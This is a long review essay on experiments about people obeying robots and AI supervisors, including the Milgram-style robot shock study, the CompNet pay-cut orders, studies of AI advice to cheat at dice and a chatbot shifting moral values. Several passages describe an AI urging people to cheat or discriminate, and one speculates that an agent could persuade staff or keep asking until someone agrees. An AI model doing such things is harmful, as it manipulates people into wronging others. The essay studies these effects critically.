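In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) at SWPS University in Poland repeated the Manitoba study's file-renaming task with Pepper, the humanoid robot that Saunderson and Nejat had used. They found that 75% of participants obeyed a human experimenter and 63% obeyed the robot, a gap less than a third the size of Manitoba's. The 12-point difference would be statistically significant only with more than about 110 people in each group, and the university's account of the study includes no sample size.

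The university's account has a clearer result about effort. People working for the human renamed 355 files on average, while people working for Pepper renamed 224, or 37% fewer. Those working for Pepper also took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 seconds for those working for the human.

These two results seem inconsistent. If everybody under the robot had taken three and a half times as long over each file, they would have renamed about 70% fewer files. Most likely, the 82 seconds is an average of individual averages, raised by a few people who hardly worked at all. The drop in the number of files is therefore a better measure of how much work people did for the robot.

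The experimenter or robot prodded people when they showed reluctance, which included pausing for more than ten seconds. A machine can apply that rule more strictly than any human supervisor would. A person who takes over a minute to rename a file has paused that long many times, so if Pepper followed the rule, it prodded the slowest workers repeatedly and they still didn't speed up. Because they stayed in their chairs, the obedience rate may have counted some of them as obedient.

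#### The test that never came

Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, gave people a task that, unlike renaming files, they had some reason to practise. Participants had to find four types of hostile vehicle in blurry radar images, with help from a coach called Alex, and could practise for as long as they liked before a test. After every 25 images they saw a score, always slightly above the pass mark. The researchers had made up the scores, and there was no test.

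Whenever a participant tried to move on to the test, the coach, Alex, urged more practice. On the fourth attempt, Alex said the participant's performance was sufficient but called further practice "absolutely essential". The fifth attempt ended the session. A program, rather than a person in another room, triggered the robots' lines when the participant submitted an image or tried to move on.

The first study had 60 people, recruited on an American university campus. Alex was a woman, a NAO or a modified Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) with a camera on top, and was either in the room or on a live video link. The second study had 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and added Baxter, a mechanical-looking humanoid about six feet tall. All of the cadets' coaches were in the room.

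People first asked to move on after about nine minutes, whether their coach was a human or a robot. After that, the students practised for another 21.5 minutes with the woman, but for less than ten minutes with either robot. The cadets practised for another 27.6 minutes with a human coach and for 8 to 11 minutes with the robots. The extra practice was shortest with Baxter, although the differences between robots were too small to be reliable.

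The number of images is more informative than the minutes. After each prod from the human coach, students did about 21 more images and cadets about 30, which is roughly one more round of 25. After each prod from the robot, they did between 7 and 11. People apparently did a few more images for the robot and then tried to leave again.

Yet accuracy on the extra images was the same for every coach, and people didn't rush them when the coach was a robot. That differs from the Polish result, perhaps because these participants thought the practice would help them pass, while the volunteers renaming files had nothing to gain from working quickly.

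Haring and colleagues had expected cadets to comply more than civilians, because military training emphasises following orders. But the cadets gave the robots about as much extra time as the students had. The habit of following orders may not transfer to a robot, which has no place in the chain of command. The cadets' human coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the participants were probably first-years, so some of her advantage over the robots may have come from her seniority.

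The first study may also understate the human's lead. The researchers excluded seven people who hadn't finished within the hour, and people who keep practising until time runs out are probably among the most compliant. If most of them had the woman as their coach, as seems likely, her true average was higher than 21.5 minutes.

Some participants said afterwards that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them. Haring and colleagues suggest that the robots did so much worse because the unhelpful feedback damaged the robots' claim to expertise, while ordinary social pressure kept people working for the human even though her feedback was no better. Like the robots, she spoke only from a script and didn't answer when people asked her anything else.

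### Dancing for Gloria Smith

People seem to obey short, strange orders from robots as readily as from humans. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) told 60 women that they were trying out a new creativity test. Most were first-year psychology students in Germany earning course credit. An instructor called Gloria Smith appeared on a screen and gave them up to 18 tasks, one at a time. For half of the women she was an animated character, and for the others she was an amateur actress filmed imitating the character.

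The tasks began with listing rhymes for "tree" and became more uncomfortable, in an order based largely on an earlier group's ratings. Gloria asked the women to sing, do a chicken dance, imitate a monkey and make a really insulting remark. She also asked them to throw a coffee cup on the floor, and finally to pocket a pen on their way out. If someone refused, Gloria asked again and then rephrased the task. The session ended if the person still refused.

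On average, the women completed 14.27 tasks for the animated Gloria and 14.43 for the human one. Across both groups, 45% did all 18. Stress and shame rose to about the same level in both groups by the end. The women found the actress more attractive and likeable, but no more authoritative.

To test whether the two instructors were equal, Schneeberger and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was a difference of the kind they specified. This is modest evidence of equality, though better than a non-significant test. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.8 more tasks with the human to 2.5 more with the character.

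The number of tasks completed is also an imperfect measure of obedience. The most common place to stop was the task of throwing the coffee cup, where 17% dropped out. Earlier raters had found insulting Gloria and picking one's nose more uncomfortable, so perhaps some people stopped at the cup because they might break someone else's property. The second most common was the sixth task, telling a favourite joke, where 15% dropped out. Some of them may not have been able to think of a joke.

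Schneeberger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Isabelle Menne that had a similar result with a NAO robot in the room. Menne used eight odd or shameful tasks, such as tearing a page out of a book, and 76% of people did all of them for the robot, compared with 77% for a human. People took longer to react to the robot's commands.

### Ten switches and forty people

Unlike most of these orders, Milgram's raised a serious moral objection. In 2023 Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński, who also worked on the Polish file-renaming study, published a shock experiment with a robot as the experimenter. Science in Poland, a news service of the Polish Press Agency, reports that 20 people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor. The researchers screened out anyone likely to know Milgram's work, and an actor played the learner.

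As in other recent versions, the shock generator had only ten switches and went up to 150 volts. In each group, 18 of 20 people (90%) pressed all ten. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

Maj told Science in Poland that, as far as the team knew, this was the first study to show people willing to harm someone on a robot's orders. The study does show this willingness if participants believed the shocks were real, but it is much weaker evidence that people obey a robot as readily as a professor.

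The difference between the groups is zero, but it has a margin of error. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.095

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 19 points either side of zero. That formula is unreliable for small groups with rates close to 100%. A better method, which builds the interval from separate ones for each group, gives about 21 points either side. So the results are compatible with the robot being 20 points less effective than the professor, which would be a large difference in practice.

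The experiment could have detected only a large difference. With 18 people obeying the professor, a standard test (Fisher's exact test) would have found a significant difference only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. If 12 had obeyed it, the rates would have been 90% and 60%, and the difference would still not have been significant. To narrow the interval to 10 points either side, the researchers would have needed about 70 people in each group, and for 5 points about 280.

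A larger sample wouldn't have solved everything, because about 90% of almost any group obeys in this procedure, as in Grzyb and Dolinski's standard condition. When nearly everybody presses all the switches whoever is in charge (a ceiling effect), the experiment can't show which experimenter has more authority.

Milgram's results suggest that obedience to robots and to humans could differ after 150 volts, where modern experiments end. In his comparable version, roughly half of the people who refused did so after that point. People might obey a robot and a professor equally until the learner first protests, but stop obeying the robot when the learner starts screaming. Ethics boards would not approve an experiment to test this.

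### Why the gap comes and goes

| Task | Machine | People in the study | Result with a human | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming files (Cormier and colleagues) | NAO | 27, judging by the percentages | 86% obeyed | 46% obeyed |
| Renaming files (Geiskkovitch and colleagues) | Disc-shaped robot; server | Groups of about 13 | 86%, probably the 2013 group | 38%; 50% |
| Renaming files (Maj and colleagues) | Pepper | Not given | 75% | 63% |
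| Radar practice, students (Haring and colleagues) | NAO; Roomba | 60 | 21.5 extra minutes | 9.6; 9.8 minutes |
| Radar practice, cadets (Haring and colleagues) | NAO; Roomba; Baxter | 91 | 27.6 extra minutes | 8.8; 11.4; 7.8 minutes |
| Embarrassing tasks (Schneeberger and colleagues) | Animated character | 60 | 14.43 of 18 tasks | 14.27 of 18 tasks |
| Ten electric shocks (Science in Poland) | Robot | 40 | 90% | 90% |

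Some of the variation between these results may be chance. The human got 40 points more obedience than the robot in the Manitoba experiment, 12 points more in the Polish file-renaming study and no more in the shock experiment. A true advantage of about 12 points for the human would fit all three, since it lies within the intervals for the Manitoba experiment (4 to 65 points) and the shock experiment (21 points either way).

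It wouldn't fit the radar studies, where the human got people to do two to three and a half times as much extra practice as the robots did. That gap is much too large to be due to chance, so something makes the robots do worse in some situations than in others.

Ceiling effects can explain the result of the shock experiment but not the Gloria Smith result, since more than half of the women stopped before the end. Another possible explanation is that Gloria's lines were recorded. In Milgram's experiments, people obeyed less when the experimenter gave orders by telephone or recording. Dolinski, who tested 40 people in each of four versions of the procedure, also found that having the experimenter in the room increased obedience. Perhaps the animated Gloria matched the actress only because the actress wasn't in the room.

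The radar study is evidence against this, because half of its students had a coach on video. People practised somewhat longer with a coach in the room than with one on screen (15.6 minutes against 11.7, a borderline result), but the human coach's advantage over the robots didn't reliably depend on whether the coach was in the room or on screen. This is only a rough check, since each condition had ten people.

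The remaining possible explanation is the kind of task. People clearly obeyed the human more than the robot when the work was long and monotonous, but not when they had to do something brief and then wait for the next instruction. A woman asked to do a chicken dance only has to decide whether to look silly for half a minute, but a volunteer facing 5,000 files has to keep deciding to stay, with more and more reasons to leave and only the same four prods from Jim.

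People may also obey a human more because it is awkward to walk out on somebody who is sitting there watching. That awkwardness would matter more as boredom grew, and most people would probably feel less of it towards a robot. This would explain why prods from the human coach kept people working for a whole round of images and prods from the robots didn't. But no one has had the same robot give orders to the same people for both a few minutes and an hour, so the idea relies on comparing results from different laboratories.

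The two Polish experiments come closest, since they share three researchers and a university. One found a gap for the dull task and the other found none for the shocks, as this explanation predicts. But the shock experiment would probably have found no gap even if the explanation were wrong.

#### Bargaining with Jim

Procedural justice could also affect how long people stay, but none of these studies varied voice, neutrality or respect. The researchers tried to make the human and the machine behave as similarly as possible. That suited their purpose, but it means the results don't show whether fair treatment would help a robot more or less than a person, or at all.

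Participants wanted a say. In Manitoba they proposed compromises, but Jim sent them back to work. In the radar studies, the coaches said nothing when people asked questions that weren't in the script. Both the human and robot supervisors were very unfair in this respect, since they never asked for participants' views or changed a decision.

A robot that bargained would be easy to test. When volunteers tried to quit, the robot could give half of them the usual prods and ask the other half how many more files they thought reasonable, then accept their answer. It might get more files by settling for another 200 than by demanding 5,000. The volunteers could also make their offer after the robot had fixed the target, as in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's 1990 experiment. This would show whether being heard by a robot has any effect on people when it can't change the result.

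### Whose orders were they?

In all of these experiments, human researchers recruited the participants and chose the task. They usually also briefed the participants and supplied the money or course credit. The participants may therefore have been obeying the researchers, with the robot only relaying their orders.

Some volunteers in the Manitoba experiment may have been deferring to the person behind the robot. When the robot announced that it would tell the head of the study they had stopped, several showed nerves or guilt. One cried, "No! Don't tell him that!" and apologised for wanting to stop the research. Cormier and colleagues noticed that authority could be "deflected" from the robot to a person. Deference to the robot itself is an even weaker explanation for the volunteers who kept working when they thought it was broken. Some volunteers had also realised that somebody was controlling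 it.

Yet obedience to the researchers can't fully explain the results, because the same researchers were behind both the man in the lab coat and the robot. If people had cared only about the researchers' wishes, the two Jims should have got the same result. The gap between them shows that it mattered who was speaking. But we can't tell how much of the robot's 46% came from the robot, how much from the researchers, and how much from people who would have stayed without prodding.

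Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no difference in obedience between a robot that seemed autonomous and one that a person controlled. This result fits both views. People may not care whether a human is behind the robot's words, or they may assume that there is one in either case, since someone at the university must have decided that the files needed renaming.

The radar studies reduced the human presence. The experimenter left the room, no operator chose the robots' words, and participants seemed unaware that anyone was watching, judging by the strong language some used with the robot. They still practised for eight to eleven minutes more than they had wanted to. But they expected the experimenter to come back and test them, so they may have spent some of that time making sure they would pass.

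It may not matter much to an employer whether staff are obeying a robot itself or the people behind it. A rota program or warehouse robot would also get its authority from the people who put it in charge, and staff who obey it out of deference to them are still obeying. The experiments model that situation reasonably well, except that participants could leave for good after an hour or so. They don't show that a robot with nobody behind it could get half of an office's staff to rename files.

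*A Matter of Height* (2025) comes closer to that case. Participants do a task on a computer and then hear that the experiment is over. While they wait, a short or a tall robot drives in with a tablet and asks them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers count how many questions each person agrees to answer. Because the request does not seem to be part of the experiment, participants have less reason to comply for the researchers' sake. However, it is still a request they can refuse, and they are still in the researchers' laboratory, waiting for their credits.

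## Orders to do wrong: unethical instructions from AI supervisors

In the robot experiments, apart from the one with electric shocks, participants mainly gave up their own time and dignity. At work, a supervisor can also order somebody to treat a third person unfairly, and the order may look like ordinary paperwork.

### A $4,151 pay cut

Four experiments with 1,701 people tested whether people are less likely to follow an unethical order when it comes from an AI. Participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the first experiment, they imagined being a human-resources officer at a company in financial trouble and had to cut an employee's salary by up to $5,000. The employee, Jamie Williams, was a 28-year-old personal assistant who earned $38,500 a year and was the single parent of a two-year-old.

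Each participant proposed a cut. A supervisor then wrote that Jamie, as a single parent, would probably be absent more often than other employees and should therefore take a larger than average cut of $4,151. After reading this, the participant gave a final figure.

Alex Davie, a senior human-resources specialist, supervised half of the participants, and an AI program called CompNet supervised the rest. Both supervisors assessed the participant's work and decided on promotions and pay rises, so the message was an order rather than advice. The researchers said nothing about how well Jamie did the job, so parenthood was the only reason for the larger cut. A separate group of 151 people rated the instruction 2.13 on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

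The researchers measured how far people moved towards the instruction:

compliance = (final cut − first cut) / (instructed cut − first cut)

Someone who ignores the supervisor scores 0, and someone who goes all the way to $4,151 scores 1. A participant who first proposed $1,000 and ended at $2,000 would score 0.32, having moved $1,000 of a possible $3,151.

Both supervisors got people to take more money from a single parent than they had first proposed, but the AI was about a quarter less effective. The average was 0.31 under the human and 0.24 under the AI, a small but statistically significant difference (d = 0.24).

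Nobody's salary was at stake in the earlier experiments, so the fourth used money that participants believed would go to another person. The researchers paired 320 people with other live participants and let each pair chat briefly. Participants then saw a fake profile that described their partner as an unemployed single parent with a child under three. They had to predict how well their partner would do in a one-minute concentration task and recommend a bonus of up to 100 cents. In a chat window, the supervisor wrote that such parents are "often tired or distracted" and that the bonus should be 8 cents, when the average was 50.

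Compliance was 0.40 with the human supervisor and 0.29 with the AI (d = 0.29), so the gap also appeared in a more realistic setting. But participants could also earn up to 20 cents if their recommendation matched the partner's performance, so some may have lowered the bonus because they believed the claim about single parents. That would still be discrimination, but it would reflect agreement with the claim more than obedience.

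### Does the supervisor need a mind?

The researchers attribute the gap to perceived mind, which covers thinking (planning ahead, reasoning) and feeling (empathy, fear). On this account, people hand moral decisions only to someone they think can understand what is at stake.

The first evidence came from participants' written reasons for their decisions. A language-processing program measured how closely the text matched four possible explanations. Perceived mind had the highest correlation, at 0.28, followed closely by the belief that the supervisor was prejudiced, at 0.27. Fear that the supervisor would take revenge had a correlation of only 0.09.

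A second analysis estimated that perceived mind contributed 0.14 to the gap in compliance, twice the actual gap of 0.07. Taken literally, this estimate means that people would have obeyed the AI more than the human if they had thought the two had equal minds. It seems likelier that some people first decided to comply and then credited their supervisor with thinking things through.

The second and third experiments were better tests because the researchers varied how much mind the supervisor seemed to have. They used the same story about Jamie, but with the instructions spoken aloud.

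| Supervisor | Perceived mind (out of 7) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| *Second experiment (443 people)* | | |
| Human | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| AI said to have emotions, with a human name and voice | 3.29 | 0.27 |
| AI said to have none, with a robotic voice | 2.47 | 0.27 |
| *Third experiment (447 people)* | | |
| Human known for empathy and foresight | 5.06 | 0.42 |
| Human with little empathy or foresight | 3.60 | 0.26 |
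| AI | 2.66 | 0.27 |

Giving the AI more of a mind made no difference to compliance. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but there was no sign of one. Giving the human more of a mind made a large difference. The human given less of a mind got no more compliance than the AI, even though participants rated that human's mind nearly a full point higher.

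These results don't fit a simple rule that people obey a supervisor more when it seems to have more of a mind. The researchers suggest that people may expect more of a human and so lose trust in one who falls short. Competence may matter too, since participants learned that the less able human had trouble planning and thinking things through, which is a good reason to doubt any instruction about pay. Participants may also assume that someone known for foresight and compassion knows something about Jamie that justifies the cut. The researchers make a similar suggestion, that people may assume a human manager has talked to Jamie and a program hasn't.

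They also used machine learning to estimate how each participant in the first experiment would have responded to the other kind of supervisor. About 90% would have complied less with the AI. The gap was wider among people who were older, had long work experience or, surprisingly, were optimistic about AI. The strongest predictor of a larger gap was a habit of following leaders without question. This resembles the radar study, in which military cadets gave robots hardly any more practice than civilians did. People who defer readily to a boss don't seem to transfer all of that deference to a program.

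### Good recommendations lose force too

If staff are less willing to discriminate on a program's orders, as these results suggest, replacing managers with software might prevent some wrongdoing. The researchers considered this but were reluctant to recommend it, mainly because many people still followed the AI's instructions.

A further reason comes from a study in China, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024), which tested the opposite kind of instruction. In six experiments (1,642 people, including those in the pilot studies), participants imagined a human manager or an algorithm urging them to do a good deed. They said how much they would give before and after hearing the recommendation, and the researchers used the same formula to calculate compliance.

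| What the supervisor recommended | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 416 hours a year of environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 98,000 steps in a week for a disability charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 5,600 yuan from a 10,000-yuan bonus, for a team member in trouble | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 5,600 yuan towards heart surgery for a colleague's child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

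The AI was less effective every time, by between 30% and 50%. The individual figures are rough because the formula can produce extreme scores. Someone who planned to give 5,500 yuan, was told 5,600 and gave 6,000 would score 5. Such scores may explain why the average for one human manager was above 1.

It is also debatable whether these instructions were plainly ethical. A pilot group thought that company charity events of this kind weren't coercive. But 416 hours a year is eight hours every weekend, and an employee who ignores a boss's advice to give up that much time may be acting sensibly.

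Still, across the two sets of experiments, people discounted both cruel and kind instructions from the AI, which is what one would expect if they discount machine orders in general, good or bad. A company that replaced its managers with software might then see a little less discrimination, but also less generosity towards a colleague with a sick child.

That conclusion combines studies that differ in more than the morality of the order. Xu and colleagues recruited through a Chinese research platform, and their participants gave up their own time or money, while in the pay experiments someone else bore the loss. No one has given the same people both kinds of order from both kinds of supervisor, which would show directly whether the discount is the same size.

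### The fear of being judged

Xu and colleagues attribute the discount to evaluation apprehension, the worry that others will think badly of you. People give more when a manager is watching partly because they want to look generous, and they may care less how they look to an algorithm.

In the experiment about the team member in trouble, people were more worried about the human manager's opinion than the algorithm's (4.25 against 3.83 out of 7). But this difference in worry accounted for only about a tenth of the gap in donations, compared with about two-fifths in the experiment about the sick child.

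The best evidence comes from a third experiment, with 272 people, in which the company was collecting for earthquake victims. Half of the participants learned that the supervisor would record everything they said and did, including this donation, in a personal evaluation report. The others learned that the supervisor would assess only their work. Compliance was 0.72 with the human and 0.50 with the algorithm when the donation was part of the evaluation, and did not differ significantly when only work was assessed.

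Whether people were watched therefore affected compliance more than who watched them. Average compliance was 0.61 when the supervisor took the donation into account and 0.26 when it didn't. An algorithm that recorded everything got nearly twice as much compliance as the average supervisor that ignored the donation. A personal evaluation report could affect somebody's pay, so some of this "apprehension" may be fear of losing money, which French and Raven would have called a response to coercive power.

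If fear of judgement causes the gap, it should vanish when nobody can judge. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, created this situation in an experiment designed for another purpose. They showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, worth ten cents each, which disappeared at a rate of one per second. Participants could press "Stop" at any time and keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus after 12 seconds, so following it cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

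Half of the participants were told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half were told that another user of the recruitment website had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the human group, which corresponds to 313 people following it in each group. The margin of error for the difference is about six points, so the experiment rules out a drop in compliance as large as a quarter when the rule comes from ChatGPT.

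Most people think a stranger on a website has more of a mind than ChatGPT, so the mind explanation predicts that people would follow the stranger's rule more. The judgement explanation predicts no difference, because neither the stranger nor ChatGPT would hold the choice against anyone. The result favours the judgement explanation. But waiting for a plus sign isn't a moral question, and a supervisor's mind may matter only when someone could get hurt.

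#### A program called Archie

If people discount an AI because it doesn't seem to judge them, they should discount it less when it is more human-like, and Xu and colleagues found that they did. In the children's home experiment, an AI that introduced itself in the first person ("Hi! I'm Archie") scored 0.62, while CyBer, which the researchers described in the third person, scored 0.42.

In the pay experiments, by contrast, people complied with the AI that had a human name and voice exactly as much as with the robotic one. Perhaps a friendly manner encourages people to do something kind but doesn't make cruelty more acceptable, though this idea depends on comparing two teams' designs. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that users may like a more personable AI but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. Employers shouldn't expect a name and a cheerful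 greeting to have a predictable effect on obedience.

### Cheating at dice

Some people may be much more willing than others to take orders from an AI. *When Humans Obey AI* describes the Obedience to AI Scale, a ten-item questionnaire developed and tested in six studies with 972 people. The scale measures whether people see AI as a legitimate authority and whether they defer to its directives. This corresponds roughly to the distinction between perceived legitimacy and compliance, although both are self-reported here.

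The researchers propose that people come to obey in two ways. One is submission, the wish to conform and let somebody else decide. The other is a mixture of dominance and exploitation, which presumably describes people who go along with an AI because it suits them. High scorers were less agreeable and less open to new experiences. They also scored higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, saw more human traits in machines, and thought less critically when using AI.

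In the sixth study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a game of dice. Participants who scored higher on the scale cheated more.

That correlation doesn't show how much cheating the chatbot caused. Manipulative people would probably cheat more at dice without any encouragement, and an instruction to take more money isn't hard for them to follow. If the second route is real, some of what the scale counts as obedience is closer to accepting a convenient excuse.

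In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 participants roll a die in private and report the number, paying them 50 pence per spot reported. Some participants first read advice to be honest or to cheat, written either by a person or by GPT-J, an early open-source language model. Others received no advice, so the researchers could measure what the AI's encouragement added.

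| What people read first | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| (Expected if everyone were honest) | 3.50 | 16.7% |
| Nothing | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| AI's advice to be honest | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| AI's advice to cheat | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Person's advice to cheat | 4.58 | 38.9% |

The AI's encouragement to cheat worked about as well as a person's, and the difference in sixes could easily be chance. These participants didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their advice, but telling other participants that theirs came from an AI made no difference (4.61). Advice to be honest had no effect.

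People did not discount the machine's advice here. Nobody could see the dice, so this again fits the idea that the discount depends on being judged. The advice also worked only when it favoured the profitable choice. Xu and colleagues' participants did become more generous on a supervisor's advice, but their money was imaginary and the supervisor knew what they gave.

People can also refuse instructions to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* mainly concerns people telling machines to cheat. It also reports that only 42% of human agents carried out a fully dishonest request in a dice task, and 26% in a tax game, although complying could earn them a bonus.

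Face-to-face requests may be harder to refuse than written ones. In *Will People Morally Crack under the Authority of a Famous Wicked Robot?*, Rea, Sciutti and Sandini (2018) used a geminoid, an android made to look like a particular person, in this case a famous one. It pressed people with morally controversial requests. Most participants hesitated and recognised that the requests were socially inappropriate, but obeyed. Many of Milgram's volunteers also obeyed while knowing something was wrong. The participants may have obeyed partly because the android looked like a celebrity.

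### Who gets the blame

In Milgram's "agentic state", people shift responsibility to whoever gave the order, which psychologists call displaced responsibility. This might work less well with a machine, because blaming a program that can't feel guilt or be punished may seem pointless. People would then feel more exposed to blame when acting on an AI's orders, which could explain why they follow fewer orders from AI than from humans.

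The dice experiment gives this idea little support. Participants divided responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (entirely mine) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). The average was 28 when they knew an AI had advised them and 27 when they knew a person had. So people mostly held themselves responsible, and assigned about as much responsibility to an AI adviser as to a human one.

Onlookers seem to agree. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 and giving 40 to an environmental charity. Some had first read advice from a person or GPT-4 to be selfish or generous. Then 633 other people decided how much to punish them, giving up one of their own points for every three they took away.

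| Advice the selfish person had received | Points spent, adviser human | Points spent, adviser AI |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Punishers spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. They spent about a fifth less on those who had followed selfish advice, whoever wrote it, and more on those who had ignored generous advice.

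The punishers assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one (36 versus 38 out of 100) when somebody had followed selfish advice, but this didn't change how much they spent on punishment. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra suggest that the difference may have been too small to affect punishment, or that people focused on the person they could punish.

Both scales let participants blame only themselves (or the person who acted) and the adviser, not the company that made the AI or the employer who installed it. These studies therefore can't show how much blame people would assign to the AI's makers. Some blame might go to the people behind the machine, as some volunteers' guilt did in the Manitoba experiment.

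Both studies were also about advisers. An adviser who suggests cheating deserves much less of the blame than a supervisor who controls your pay and orders it. Earlier experiments that Leib, Köbis and Soraperra cite found that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm does it. If that holds for supervisors, Jamie's colleagues might protest less about a cut that CompNet ordered, even though the HR officer who carried it out was just as much to blame.

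### One message from CompNet

CompNet sent a single instruction that the researchers had written in advance, so it couldn't answer objections or offer a better reason. The chat in the fourth experiment was also scripted, and in the coins experiment ChatGPT was only a name attached to a rule. These studies therefore measure how people respond to the label "AI", at a time when many participants had never worked with one. They can't show how often people would follow unethical orders from an agent as capable as those of late 2026, which can argue and remember what persuaded someone last time.

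*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that talking with an AI can change what people think is wrong. Participants rated how wrong various acts were and how much punishment each deserved, discussed them aloud with a chatbot, and rated them again. The changes in their ratings were still present about two weeks later. An agent that can do this may not need people to obey an order they object to, because it could first persuade them that the act is acceptable.

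Working under an AI for a long time could weaken or strengthen the discount. Early evidence cited in the paper on the pay experiments suggests that aversion to AI fades with time, especially when the system is human-like. But the employee at Andon Market who called Luna a "non-entity" had worked under it for months.

Even if people stayed less willing to follow wrongful orders from an AI than from a human, that reluctance would protect people less than it seems to, because a program can put the same request to many employees. Suppose 40% of staff would carry out a wrongful order from a human manager, and 30% would do so for an AI. A manager who asks one person and is too embarrassed to try again would succeed 40% of the time. If the AI asks five people separately, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

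## Over-compliance: following a machine that is mistaken

The HR officers who cut Jamie's pay could see what was wrong with CompNet's order, because it gave single parenthood as the reason. People who follow a mistaken machine often have no such clear sign. The bad instruction looks like the good ones before it, or they notice something odd but assume the machine has better information than they do. To refuse a mistaken order, people therefore need enough information to recognize the mistake, as well as the courage to refuse.

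If Maria always follows the program that tells her when to turn residents, nobody should blame her for mistakes she couldn't have spotted. But if it tells her to turn Mr Hale onto his left side, and she does so despite a card above his bed warning that his left hip is broken, she didn't use the evidence in front of her.

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named this habit automation bias, which means using a machine's output as a substitute for looking and thinking. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt despite evidence against it, such as turning Mr Hale onto his broken hip. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came. Maria would make one if the program's sensor had failed and she walked past a resident with a reddening heel because nothing was due on the screen.

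Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in 1999 with students flying a simulated aircraft. All of the students had gauges that they knew to be accurate, and some also had a computer that prompted them to act. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two times in three. Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. When the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down although the other instruments showed nothing wrong.

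Experiments on obeying robots measure only errors of commission, because a silent robot gives no order to obey.

### The robot in the smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it fail. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and in some sessions it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

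The researchers then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the door they had used to enter the building, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by team member Wagner, shows that half of them had seen it get lost.

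The team then tested what would stop people from following the robot. They ran 16 more volunteers through versions with worse robots, including one that an experimenter said had broken down and one that pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that 37 of all 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment had followed, so 11 of the 16 in the later versions did too. Some of them headed for the blocked room.

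Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot had become an authority figure, which people trusted more under time pressure. But I'm not convinced that the 26 people in the main experiment were wrong to follow it. The smoke was in the corridor they had come along, and the robot pointed to another way out. People in real fires tend to leave by the door they entered, and Wagner's slides cite the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, as an example of a crowd blocking one exit. A robot that gets people to use an unfamiliar exit may be doing what it should. The stronger evidence of over-compliance comes from the people who followed the robot towards the blocked room, but that version had only six participants.

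The slides also show that few participants noticed the exit sign because they were concentrating on the robot, so most weren't choosing the robot over the sign. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues found something similar in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, where students followed a delivery robot round a university library. At one stop, only half of the students noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, and nobody reported noticing it when the robot was more engaging. This is still a problem for designers of guide robots, but it has more to do with where people direct their attention than with deference.

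Participants also rated the emergency low on realism, so some may just have been acting as if it were real. But the effect held up in a later experiment. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part in another experiment, and a robot offered to lead them to an exit that was further away and less familiar. About 95% followed it.

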